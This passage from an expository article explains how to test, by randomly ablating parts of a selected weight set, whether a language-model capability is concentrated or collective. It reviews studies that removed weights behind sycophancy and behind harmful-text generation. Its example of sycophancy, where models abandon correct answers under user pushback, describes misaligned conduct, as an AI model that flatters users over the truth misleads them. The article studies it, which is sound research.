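# Testing by random removal whether a capability depends on many weights together or on a few critical ones

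## What the test asks and where it came from

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values adjusted during training. Researchers can set a tiny group of these values to zero and find that one ability gets much worse while most others stay the same. They can then remove values at random from within that group to find out whether the loss comes from many of them or only a handful. This method is a kind of ablation study, a name that comes from neuroscience, where experimenters damage or silence neural tissue and observe what the animal can no longer do.

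### Weights, layers and ablation

The adjustable values in a network are called weights, or parameters. A weight sets how strongly one signal affects another. In the simplest case, a unit (also called a neuron) multiplies each number it receives by a separate weight, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a simple transformation. Engineers store weights in grids called weight matrices, in which one row typically holds all the weights that feed one unit. A layer is one stage of processing with its own matrices, and its output becomes the input of the next layer.

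Most large language models use a design called the transformer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each position separately. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) worked with two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. Each layer of these models has four attention matrices and three perceptron matrices. Across all layers, these matrices hold billions of weights.

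To ablate a weight is to remove its contribution, most simply by setting it to zero, while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This removes much less than ablating a neuron. In the model of about 1.5 billion parameters that *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes, removing one neuron removes 4,608 weights. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) makes the same distinction for image classifiers. Zeroing one parameter is not equivalent to ablating a neuron, so conclusions about one do not carry over to the other.

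Damage is the fall in a capability, measured by running the same test before and after the ablation and subtracting the second score from the first. In *Scalpel and Brush*, the intact model solved 88% of one kind of mathematics problem. With a random 5% of neurons removed from every layer, it solved 48%; with 10% removed, 22%; and with 20% removed, none. On a second kind of problem, the same removals lowered the score from 92% to 90%, 64% and 18%. Removing 5% of the neurons therefore lowered one score by 40 points and the other by 2, so a damage figure means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

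### One loss, two explanations

Suppose a language model answers 70% of a set of arithmetic questions correctly. Researchers rank its weights by an importance score, which estimates how much each weight matters for arithmetic, and set the top 1,000 to zero. Accuracy drops to 30%. Did all 1,000 weights contribute to the 40-point drop, or would removing just three of them have caused it?

The preceding numbers are invented, but the situation is real. Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that they had selected for their part in sycophancy, here meaning a model's readiness to give up a correct answer because the user disagrees. On questions phrased like those used to select the weights, Llama gave way 57.4% of the time when intact and 37.5% after the ablation. Zeroing 1,000 other weights, drawn at random from the same matrices and with similar magnitudes, left the rate at 57.4%, so the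 choice of weights clearly mattered. The scores cannot show how many of the 1,000 selected weights caused the drop, because the researchers scored each weight individually and then zeroed all of them at once. As they note in their mathematical appendix, two weights with small scores may have a large effect when zeroed together, while two with large scores may partly duplicate each other.

In the arithmetic example, one extreme is that removing each weight lowers the score by 0.04 points and the losses add up. At the other extreme, three weights account for a little over 13 points each, and removing the remaining 997 has no effect. The model ends up at 30% in both cases.

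A capability is *collective*, with respect to the selected set, when the damage comes from many weights and none of them accounts for much of it. It is *concentrated* when most of the damage comes from a few. An *individually critical* weight is one whose ablation alone causes a large part of the full damage. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing a single weight in Mistral-7B, a language model, lowered its score on a science test from 80.3% to 25.6%. Collective and concentrated are the ends of a scale, and a set in which forty weights out of a thousand cause most of the damage falls between them.

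A capability can be concentrated in a few weights even if none is critical on its own, because two weights may back each other up, so that losing either one is harmless but losing both is ruinous. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found a weaker form of this in some pairs of units in a small network for reading handwritten digits. Ablating both units did more harm than the two separate losses added together. Individual units in the same network also differed widely in importance. Of the 20 units in the first hidden layer, ablating one alone lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while ablating another lowered it by only 1.4.

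The test concerns only the selected set of weights, not the rest of the network. The thousand weights in the sycophancy experiment are roughly one ten-millionth of those eligible for removal, fewer than in a single row of one matrix, yet sycophancy may still depend about equally on all of them. This distinction is easy to lose when researchers describe a mechanism as compact. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, traced the production of harmful text to about 0.0005% of a model's parameters. In a model with eight billion weights, that is some 40,000, easily enough for the capability to depend on many weights together or on only a few critical ones.

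The experimenter zeroes a random 10% of the selected weights, measures the drop in performance, restores the weights, and repeats this with new random draws. The experimenter then does the same at 25%, 50% and 75%, and finally zeroes the whole set, which can be done in only one way. The drops are compared across proportions and between draws at the same proportion. If a thousand weights contribute equally to arithmetic, zeroing any random half of them lowers the score by about 20 points. If arithmetic depends on only three weights, one random half may contain all three and another none, so the drop can be anything from zero to the full 40 points. Comparing draws at the same proportion is essential because the average drop can follow the same straight line in both cases.

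### Early experiments with random removal

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), a review of methods shared by neuroscience and machine learning, explains that ablating single neurons in a living brain is technically difficult. In an artificial network, an experimenter can silence any part, record every effect and then restore the part. Researchers did this with image classifiers well before anyone did it with today's language models.

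In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) removed individual weights, as the present test does, from AlexNet, a network that names the object in a photograph. They set a growing random share of the weights leading into one layer at a time to zero and averaged three to five runs. The intact network had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. When they removed half the weights of the first convolutional layer (a layer that scans the image for small patterns), that figure fell to 26.9%. It was 60.7% when they removed half the weights of the second convolutional layer instead, and at least 70.8% for each of the next three.

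The curves also differed in shape. Performance fell roughly linearly in the first layer, where a linear fit explained 93% of the variation, but much less so in the later ones, where it explained 55%. Removing whole units almost always hurt performance more than removing the same share of scattered weights. Cheney and colleagues suggest that a unit that has lost some of its weights can still transmit much of its information, while a missing unit transmits none. However, they drew the weights from an entire layer, without first selecting those relevant to a capability.

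A year later, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used random removal in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* to study why some networks cope well with new data while others only memorize their training examples. They used three image networks, ranging from a small one for handwritten digits to a 50-layer one for photographs. They shuffled some or all of the labels in the training data, because a network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing them. They then set the outputs of a growing random group of units to zero and tracked accuracy on the training data, since shuffled labels offer nothing to generalize from. They repeated this for ten random orderings of the units.

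Accuracy fell faster in the networks that had memorized. The contrast also appeared without any shuffling. Among 200 networks of identical design trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images withstood removal better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the removal curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

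Morcos and colleagues describe the fragile networks as more reliant on single directions. In the simplest case, a direction is the output of one unit. They explain that memorizing takes up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be in use. A steep early fall in performance can therefore mean that a large number of units matter, although the phrase "reliant on single directions" can wrongly suggest that only a few do. A network that depended on three units out of thousands would usually survive the random loss of a few per cent of its units, because the removal would miss all three.

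One of their side experiments shows why the removed share has to grow so large. They trained some networks with dropout, which randomly silences a fixed fraction of units during training. These networks lost little accuracy until removal reached about that fraction. Beyond it, the ones that had learned random labels deteriorated much faster than the others, revealing a dependence that smaller removals would not have exposed. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a network could copy its information into just enough spare units to survive training.

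The best-known aim of interpretability work at the time was to find units that respond to one recognizable thing, and here the results were discouraging. Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a class-selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class of image that excites it most and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. The index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to everything, to 1, for a unit that responds to one class only. It hardly predicted how much harm a unit's removal would do. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in a network for small colour pictures, where the more selective units were if anything the less important ones.

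Later work qualified this finding. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and others that measured the largest accuracy drop for any single class, rather than the drop in overall accuracy. It found a weak but significant relation between selectivity and importance. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many others were unimportant. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018), a reply to the original paper, objects to part of the evidence because measures of this kind differ greatly between layers. Removing the lowest-ranked units across a whole network may therefore amount to removing the first layer. The result would then show how important that layer is, without testing the measure.

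These earlier experiments differ from the test described above in two ways. First, Morcos and colleagues state explicitly that they silenced the activity of units and left the weights untouched. Second, they used the ten orderings to check that their results didn't depend on a particular order, and plotted the variation between orderings as error bars, whereas the test uses that variation as the main evidence of whether a capability is collective or concentrated.

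*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a design closer to this test. It studies small networks that had learned clock-style arithmetic, sorting their neurons into clusters and then removing growing numbers at random from one cluster at a time. In two of the clusters, of four neurons each, deleting every neuron barely changed accuracy. The test's question does not apply to such clusters, because there is almost no loss of accuracy to attribute to many neurons together or to a few critical ones.

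### Why the answer matters

If removing a set of weights causes a large drop in performance on an arithmetic test, the model needs something in that set to pass the test. The drop does not show that the set holds the model's knowledge of arithmetic or that it does nothing else. The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned lost most of their ability to write harmful text but could still largely recognize a harmful request and explain the danger. Shapira and colleagues chose weights using only examples of sycophancy, but those weights had a wider function, since removing them also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. If removing just three of the set's 1,000 weights causes nearly all the damage, the phrase "the weights for arithmetic" fits at most those three, and the other 997 are in the set only because of their ranking.

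Whether a capability depends on many weights or a few may also affect how easily it returns after removal. Meyes and colleagues deleted a quarter of the filters, or pattern detectors, in one of the two most important layers of an image network. One further pass through the training data brought accuracy to within one percentage point of the original. After repeated rounds, with about 80% of the layer's filters gone, retraining still brought accuracy to within four points. In language models, Orgad and colleagues found that further training on harmful examples largely restored the ability they had removed, although some of the restored answers had the form of harmful advice without usable content. Total recovery figures do not show whether concentration makes a capability return more readily, as it may if training has only a few weights to replace or work around, or less readily, as it may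 if the rest of the network cannot easily take over the job of those weights.

Engineers also remove weights to compress models. They routinely set a fraction of the weights to zero to save memory and, with suitable hardware or software, time, as *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) describes. Performance need not fall in proportion to the fraction removed. In the mathematics and coding models of *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), the decline became much steeper beyond roughly 15% to 20%. A capability that depends on many weights together should weaken noticeably before it fails, at least where the weights' effects roughly add up. One that depends on a few critical weights can survive a heavy cut intact and then vanish when one more weight is removed, and a general quality score may not register the loss. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*,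 Faumi (2026) removed 30% of the perceptron neurons of GPT-2, a small older language model, choosing them by magnitude. On a task that requires completing a sentence with the right one of two names, the pruned model was correct only 17.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. Yet its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 74.6, better than the 140.1 of a version that had lost attention components at random.

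## Choosing the weights and the comparison sets

Faumi used magnitude, the simplest importance score in use, to choose which GPT-2 neurons to remove. Other scores also depend on what the model does with particular examples. The score determines which weights enter the selected set, and therefore which weights random removal can test.

### Importance scores

The magnitude of a weight w is its absolute value:

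score = |w|

Engineers compressing a model zero the weights with the lowest scores, whereas an experimenter looking for a capability selects those with the highest. Scoring weights by magnitude requires no data, so the ranking is the same for every capability.

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, looked for weights that matter for mathematics with a score adapted from a compression method called Wanda. It multiplies the size of a weight by the strength of the signal that reaches it. For the weight that connects input j to unit i, the score is

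score = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the summed squares of the values that input j takes across an example. They added up these scores over as many as 500 mathematics problems. A small weight on a busy input can outrank a large weight on an input that is nearly always silent. The method is cheap because it only requires running the model forwards. However, a weight gets the same score whether its signal pushes the model towards the right answer or away from it.

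The signed first-order score does separate the two. It starts from the loss, written ℓ, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a given response. A rise in the loss means that the response has become less likely. The gradient ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. A Taylor expansion uses the gradient and higher derivatives to estimate the loss after w changes by an amount δ:

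ℓ(w + δ) = ℓ(w) + δ · ∂ℓ/∂w + ½ δ² · ∂²ℓ/∂w² + …

Zeroing the weight changes it by δ = −w. Substituting this and dropping the squared and higher terms gives

ℓ(0) − ℓ(w) ≈ −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

The right-hand side is the score. In this convention, which Shapira and colleagues use, a positive score means that removing the weight should make the response less likely, so the weight supports the behaviour. Some papers leave out the minus sign, so their supporting weights have negative scores. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every weight at once, whereas measuring the effects directly would take a separate run for each of several billion weights.

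A small example shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose a unit has two weights, 1.5 and −0.5, and each receives an input of 1, so the weighted sum is z = 1. Let the probability of the right answer be 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.731, so the loss is 0.313. The gradient for each weight is −(1 − 0.731) = −0.269.

| Weight | Score | Loss after zeroing | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +0.403 | 0.974 | +0.661 |
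| −0.5 | −0.134 | 0.201 | −0.112 |

The scores have the right signs and order, but the first is well below the actual change. Scoring by magnitude would give 1.5 and 0.5, which would not show that the second weight works against the right answer.

### Scoring on two datasets

The highest-scoring weights for arithmetic include many that the model needs for any text. When Christ and colleagues zeroed the top weights for mathematics, the models lost reading comprehension and general knowledge along with their mathematical ability. The researchers then also scored the weights on a non-mathematical task and dropped every weight that ranked near the top for both. Zeroing the remaining weights still destroyed mathematical ability, but it harmed the other abilities about as much as random removal did.

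Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used the same subtraction with the signed score. They scored the weights on 412 examples of harmful responses, the target behaviour, and on 412 examples of ordinary instruction-following, the behaviour they wanted to keep. They then selected the weights in the top fraction for harmful responses that were not also in the top fraction for instruction-following. An earlier trial with 128 ordinary examples had worked less well, and using more than 412 brought no meaningful improvement.

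They kept the sign when ranking weights for the target behaviour, because they wanted only weights that support it. For ordinary behaviour they used absolute values, because a weight that helps on some questions and hurts on others can have a signed average near zero, even though removing it would disturb all of them. Shapira and colleagues also took the absolute value on each example before averaging.

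Orgad and colleagues chose the two cut-offs by testing various settings on 100 further examples. Among the settings that brought harmfulness below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they kept the one with the best factual recall. If none got that low, they took the least harmful setting among those that reduced factual accuracy by at most 10%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the candidates were the top 0.004% of weights for the target, but the sets they removed from their models made up only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters. Well over half of Llama's candidates must therefore have been on the protected list too.

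Shapira and colleagues first protected the 0.005% of weights in each matrix that mattered most for the behaviour they wanted to preserve. They then ranked the remaining weights by their score for sycophancy and selected the top 1,000 across the model. Their target set held 512 examples in which the model had given way to the user. Their preservation set also held 512 examples. Half were general instructions, and half were factual questions from the same two collections as the target examples, but without any opinion from the user. These factual questions help to protect the weights that a model needs to read a question and choose an option.

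Raw scores can differ in scale from one matrix to another, so Shapira and colleagues converted them to percentile ranks within each matrix before pooling them. This spreads the selected weights across all the matrices, whatever the raw scores are. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 eligible matrices, seven in each of its 32 layers, so a set of 1,000 weights includes between four and five per matrix on average, with more from the larger matrices. If a behaviour depended on fifty weights in a single matrix, the set would include only the top few of them, and its other weights would come from matrices that may have little to do with the behaviour. A set that extends over every layer is therefore not evidence that the capability does.

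The formatting of the examples can affect which weights are selected. Orgad and colleagues got much better results when they scored the weights on plain text, without the markers that separate the turns of a chat. They suspect that with the markers present, the scores pick out weights that process the layout of a conversation.

### How selection shapes the result

Every method needs a cut-off, and a loose one includes many weights that do almost nothing. Christ and colleagues tried cut-offs from the top 0.01% to the top 15%. For a Llama model with about a billion weights, they reported removal results at 15%, or more than a hundred million candidates before the subtraction. Suppose that removing 20 particular weights causes all the damage to arithmetic. Those weights are 20% of a selected set of 100 but only 0.2% of a set of 10,000, so the capability looks far more concentrated in the larger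 set even though the model is the same. It is safer to report both the number and the share of weights that matter, and to repeat the test with a smaller set.

The ranking also takes for granted that damage is additive, because to first order the predicted effect of zeroing a whole set is just the sum of its members' scores. The next term of the expansion shows what this leaves out:

change in loss ≈ Σ s(w) + ½ Σ w² · H_ww + ½ Σ w · v · H_wv

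Here s(w) is the score of weight w, and H_wv is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w and v, which measures how the gradient for one weight changes as the other changes. The last sum adds up the interactions between all ordered pairs of different weights in the set. Shapira and colleagues point out that choosing very few weights does not guarantee that these interaction terms are small.

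The two-weight unit shows how large the omission can be. If both weights are now 3 and the inputs are still 1, then z = 6 and the right answer has a probability of 99.8%. Each weight has a score of only 0.007. Zeroing one lowers the probability to 95.3% and raises the loss by 0.046. Zeroing both lowers the probability to 50% and raises the loss by 0.691, which is more than seven times the two separate increases combined and nearly fifty times the sum of the scores. Each weight largely compensates for the loss of the other, so both get low scores, and a weight with a score of 0.1 would be selected ahead of either.

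Rescoring would expose some of these cases, since the second weight's score jumps from 0.007 to 0.142 once the first is removed. Shapira and colleagues did not rescore. A set chosen without rescoring favours weights that matter on their own, so a capability that relies on weights that back each other up may partly survive the removal of that set.

Gradients can also poorly predict the measured effects of removing components one at a time. In *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of whole numbers, with ten training runs for each task. Each model had 20 components: 16 attention heads, which are the parallel units of the attention parts, and four perceptron parts. Ye measured the overall size of each component's gradient, then replaced the component's output with its average value and recorded the drop in accuracy. Ye trained the models on lists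 of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer ones.

For reversal, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.73. The average for sorting was 0.32, and one model's correlation was −0.11. In that model, removing two components with low gradients but large measured effects cut accuracy from 65% to 33%, while removing two with high gradients but small measured effects raised it to 68.5%. Ye describes the damage from removing low-gradient components as consistent, but the 32-point loss comes from this one model, which had the worst agreement of the ten.

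Ye's experiment is a reason for caution about gradients in general, but it does not measure the error of the signed score, because Ye used the size of the gradient without multiplying it by the weight and compared whole components in tiny models. Still, a gradient describes the effect of a slight change, and zeroing a weight is often a larger one, as the example with two weights of 3 shows. The scores are therefore best used to choose which weights to test. Showing that those weights matter requires zeroing them, as Orgad and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues both did.

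### Building the comparison sets

The matched random control tests whether zeroing any other weights would do the same damage if they matched the selected weights in number, size and location. Orgad and colleagues build this control one matrix at a time. They sort the selected weights by absolute value into 20 bins and, for each bin, draw an equal number of unselected weights of similar size from the same matrix. When a bin has too few unselected weights, they draw from neighbouring bins. They repeat the draw three times.

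Shapira and colleagues divide all the weights in the matrix, not just the selected ones, into ten bins, which gives a looser match for the largest weights. Because the signed score contains w as a factor, the selected weights in the highest bin may be among its very largest, while a random draw from that bin would mostly pick smaller ones. Christ and colleagues match only the number of weights, so differences in size between the selected and random weights remain a possible explanation for their result.

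None of these controls matches the selected weights by row. The selected weights may be concentrated in a few units while the random ones are spread out, and in Cheney and colleagues' image network, removing spread-out weights usually did less harm. Orgad and colleagues deliberately left rows unmatched because the choice of units was part of what they were testing. An experimenter who finds that the selected weights are concentrated in this way could add a control whose random weights are equally concentrated by row.

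A random set is also a weak comparison, because most weights in a model with billions of them have no noticeable effect on their own. Orgad and colleagues found that removing a matched random set did almost nothing to any ability. A stricter comparison keeps the selected weights and zeroes the same number of weights ranked just below them. If the score is informative, removing these should do less damage than removing the selected set but more than removing a random one, as Orgad and colleagues observed. If it does nearly as much damage as removing the selected set, the cut-off has split a larger group of relevant weights, and the random-removal test will cover only part of what supports the capability.

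Comparison with a set selected for a different capability also tests whether the procedure returns much the same general-purpose weights whatever the target. Shapira and colleagues repeated their selection on trivia questions that contained no claims from a user or anyone else. Only 0.7% of the resulting weights in Qwen, and 1.0% in Llama, were also in the sycophancy set. When Orgad and colleagues zeroed the weights they had selected for trivia, both factual accuracy and the production of harmful text declined, so the method does not yield a cleanly separable set for every capability.

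### Reselecting with fresh data

The selected set also depends on which examples happened to be in the two datasets. To check how much, Shapira and colleagues drew new examples for both, repeated the selection under three random seeds and compared the resulting sets in pairs. For two sets A and B of k weights each, the overlap is

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

where |A ∩ B| is the number of weights that appear in both. The average was 84.7% in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen. Two random sets of 1,000 weights from several billion would almost never share even one, so the selection is far from arbitrary. Still, three in ten of Qwen's weights changed with the examples.

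Differences between versions of the set are harmless if they involve only weights just above the cut-off that contribute little. But if an individually critical weight is in one version and missing from another, the random-removal test could make the same capability look concentrated with the first and collective with the second. The overlap figure doesn't show which case applies, so it makes sense to measure the full damage for each version and, if it varies, to run the random-removal test on more than one.

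Using more examples can also make the selected weights more specific to the capability. Christ and colleagues found that one mathematical and one non-mathematical example were enough to locate weights for mathematics, but removing those weights harmed other abilities more than removing weights selected with 500 examples of each kind.

### When the test is worth running

Zeroing the full set must cause a large drop on data that wasn't used to choose the weights or set the cut-offs. Shapira and colleagues tested their sets on new questions from the same collections, on a collection they had held out entirely, and on kinds of pressure absent from the selection data. In one test, the user disputed an answer Llama had already given, and Llama gave way 84.7% of the time before the ablation and 48.6% after it. A drop confined to the original wording would suggest that the weights are specific to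 particular phrases.

The drop in accuracy from zeroing the full set must also be large compared with the measurement error. On a test of 500 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If zeroing the full set lowers accuracy by only 4 points and the damage is additive, zeroing a random half lowers it by 2 on average, and the differences between draws are too small to distinguish from measurement error. They are much easier to detect when the full drop is 40 points.

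On the same data, removing the matched random set should cause little or no damage, and removing the next-ranked weights should cause clearly less damage than removing the selected set. In the test with disputed answers, removing the random set left Llama's rate unchanged at 84.7%.

Removing the chosen weights must also leave other capabilities intact. Across twelve general tests, removing the sycophancy weights lowered Llama's scores by at most 3.2 points, on science questions, and Qwen's by at most 3.7, on a programming test. Without this check, a set selected for arithmetic could include a single weight that the whole model needs, such as the one in Mistral-7B. Random removal would correctly identify that weight as critical, but the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it is specific to arithmetic.

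## Removing random parts of the set, step by step

Once a selected set has passed these checks, the experimenter can begin removing random parts of it.

1. Fix the selected set, the metric and the held-out questions, and do not change them after seeing a result.
2. Score the intact model, zero the whole set and score it again. The difference is the full damage.
3. Choose the removed fractions, for example 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%.
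4. For a set of k weights and a removed fraction p, draw p × k weights at random from the set.
5. Set those weights to zero.
6. Measure the target capability and at least one capability that should survive.
7. Write the original values back.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 with new draws, then move to the next fraction.
9. Report the damage from every draw as well as the average at each fraction.

In pseudocode, the loop looks like this:

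```
original  = copy of the k selected weights
base      = score(model, target_questions)
base_kept = score(model, preserved_questions)

for p in [0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 0.90]:
    for i in 1 .. 20:
        draw = random_sample(selected_set, size = round(p * k))
        set every weight in draw to 0
        damage      = base - score(model, target_questions)
        damage_kept = base_kept - score(model, preserved_questions)
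        save p, i, draw, damage, damage_kept
        write original values back
```

Every draw should be scored on the same questions, because this greatly reduces measurement error. Suppose a removal turns 60 right answers out of 1,000 into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones. The damage is 4 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the ablated model had answered a different 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 2.2 points for accuracies near 50%. The model should also always choose its most probable next word (greedy decoding), since randomness in the answers would look like a difference between draws. With greedy decoding, rescoring the intact model at the end is a simple check that the weights were restored correctly.

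Some behaviours are defined by a difference between two answers. Shapira and colleagues, for example, count how often a model changes its answer after a user objects. After the ablation, they collect a new set of the model's answers without the objection. If they reused the intact model's answers, their count would include changes caused by the ablation rather than the objection.

### Drawing the subsets

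The pseudocode removes a fixed number of weights. An alternative is to remove each weight independently with a fixed probability, but then the number removed also varies between draws. For a 10% draw from 1,000 weights, that number would have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 9.5, which would add to the differences between draws for no benefit.

The draws at different fractions can be independent or nested. In a nested design, the experimenter puts the set in a random order and removes the first 10%, then the first 25%, and so on, so each larger subset contains the smaller ones. Morcos and colleagues removed units this way. A nested design makes a critical weight easier to trace, because damage jumps between two neighbouring fractions and the weight must be among those newly removed at that step. But if a critical weight comes early in an ordering, damage stays high at every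 later fraction, so twenty orderings measured at five fractions give only twenty independent samples, while independent draws give a hundred. Independent draws are therefore the better default, with a few nested orderings as a follow-up.

Draws can also be uniform, so that every subset of the right size is equally likely, or balanced, so that each layer or matrix loses the same share of its selected weights. Balancing by matrix is often impossible because the sets that Shapira and colleagues selected have only a handful of weights per matrix on average, so removing 10% would mean removing less than one weight from each. Balancing by layer is feasible, since a Llama layer has about 31 of the 1,000 weights.

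However, balanced draws can hide concentration. Suppose removing the set's 30 weights in one layer causes the full 40-point drop, with each weight contributing equally. A balanced 10% draw always removes three of them, so the damage is always 4 points. A uniform 10% draw usually removes between one and five, so the damage usually ranges from about 1 to 7 points. Uniform draws are therefore the right choice for testing the set as a whole, and balanced draws are useful afterwards for checking whether weights within a layer differ.

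### How many draws are enough

A draw at removed fraction p contains any given weight with probability p. If the draws are independent, the probability that n of them all omit it is

P(all omit) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each draw removes a random 10% of the set (p = 0.1), the probability that every draw misses a given critical weight is 0.73 with three draws and 0.59 with five. An experiment with five draws will therefore miss that weight more often than not. Reducing the probability below 5% takes 29 draws.

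Larger fractions need fewer draws, but there the draws may all contain the critical weight. The damage would then be high every time, with no contrast between draws to reveal the cause. The probability that all n draws agree about the weight, whether they contain it or omit it, is

P(all agree) = pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

| Removed fraction | 3 draws | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
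| 25% or 75% | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |

Draws that remove half the set are by far the most informative about a single weight. Five such draws leave a risk of about 6% of missing a critical weight, and six leave about 3%. A few draws that each remove only a small fraction of the set cannot rule out a critical weight, even if the results barely vary.

Detecting weights that back each other up requires removing a large fraction p of the set in each draw. A draw reveals a pair of such weights only if it removes both, which has a probability of about p². At p = 0.1 that is 1%, so twenty draws would miss the pair 82% of the time. At p = 0.5, twenty draws would miss it only 0.3% of the time. For a group of five weights, any one of which is enough to preserve the capability, the probability that a draw removes all five is about 3% at p = 0.5 and 59% at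 p = 0.9.

The number of draws also limits how precisely the spread between them can be estimated. If damage is roughly normally distributed across draws, the relative standard error of the standard deviation estimated from n draws is about 1/√(2(n − 1)). This is 50% for three draws, 35% for five and 16% for twenty. Twenty draws per fraction is a reasonable standard for a first experiment, and extra draws are most useful at the fraction that removes 50% of the set.

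Reporting every draw matters most when each draw removes a small fraction of the set. If one weight causes the full 40-point drop, about two of twenty draws at 10% will include it. Those two will show a 40-point drop, and the other eighteen will show none. The average drop is 4 points, the same as if 1,000 weights contributed equally, so an experimenter who reports only the average or discards the two outliers will miss the critical weight.

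### What replaces a removed weight

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but the zero itself can cause damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which replacing a component's output harms a model. In *deletion*, the model loses information about the input. In *spoofing*, the replacement value gives later layers misleading information, so they may respond as if the input were different or in a way that never arose in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model needed the component.

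To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction for input x, M(x, a) is its prediction when the component's output is fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. The constant is found by gradient descent, starting from the component's average output. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and none of them does less damage than the best one.

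Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with a name-completion task like the one Faumi used. For the median attention head or perceptron block, replacing the output with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average. Most of the measured damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from spoofing.

These figures describe whole components, and a single weight is a much smaller intervention. The reasoning still carries over, because a weight's contribution is also a quantity that varies with the input. After the removal of a subset R, the weighted sum of unit i becomes

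z_i = Σ_{j not in R} w_ij · x_j + c_i

where c_i is a constant that the experimenter may choose. Plain zeroing sets c_i to 0. The equivalent of using the average is c_i = Σ_{j in R} w_ij · x̄_j, where x̄_j is the average of input j. The equivalent of optimal ablation is to train c_i. Li and Janson note that some compression methods already do something similar by adding a constant after zeroing weights.

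Suppose a weight of 0.5 receives an input that always lies between 9 and 11, so it contributes between 4.5 and 5.5 to the unit's sum. Zeroing the weight lowers the sum by about 5 on every input, although only the variation of up to 0.5 in either direction carries information. Setting c_i to 5 removes that information and keeps the average the same. If a weight looks critical when zeroed but harmless after this correction, it was mainly supplying a constant.

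Replacing a weight with the average weight of its matrix is not an equivalent method, because the connection would still transmit x_j at a different strength. The unit would therefore keep receiving the information that the ablation should remove.

How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the model. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) removed random attention neurons in steps of 10% until none remained, using three seeds. With half of the neurons removed, Mistral-7B's accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) fell from 60.1% to 48.0% when their outputs were replaced with zeros, and to 49.7% when they were replaced with averages. Using values recorded on random tokens lowered it to 26.1%. In an image model, zeros and averages gave the same mean accuracy of 48.7%, down from 80.3%. Pochinkov and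 colleagues attribute almost all of the loss in that model to which neurons they removed. Zeros and averages gave similar results because most attention neurons have outputs centred near zero. Morcos and colleagues found zeros significantly less damaging than averages in their network for small colour pictures.

Zeroing is a sensible default for random removal because the signed score predicts the effect of zeroing. The experimenter should then repeat the full removal and a few draws at each fraction with the average-based constants. The constants take little compute because each weight's share, w_ij · x̄_j, needs to be computed only once, in the intact model. If the damage shrinks substantially, the experimenter should use the constants for the whole test.

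Trained constants are harder to use here because the best values depend on which other parts are missing. Li and Janson consider it impractical to optimize them again for every candidate in a large search. They also acknowledge that optimal constants may bring out mechanisms the intact model did not use for the task. An experimenter might train the constants for the full set and a few draws, on examples separate from the held-out questions.

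### The reverse trial

A reverse trial keeps a random part of the selected set and zeroes the rest. Keeping 10% is the same as an ordinary trial that removes 90%. The experimenter learns more by also running a trial that removes only that same 10% and comparing the two results.

Let S be the selected set, R the random part and D the damage from removing a group of weights. Keeping R while removing the rest restores

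restored = D(S) − D(S without R)

If damage is additive, this equals D(R), the loss from removing R alone. A gap between the two is evidence of interaction. In the following invented cases, the full damage is 40 points and R is half of the set.

| What supports the capability | Loss from removing R | Loss from removing the rest | Restored by keeping R |
|---|---|---|---|
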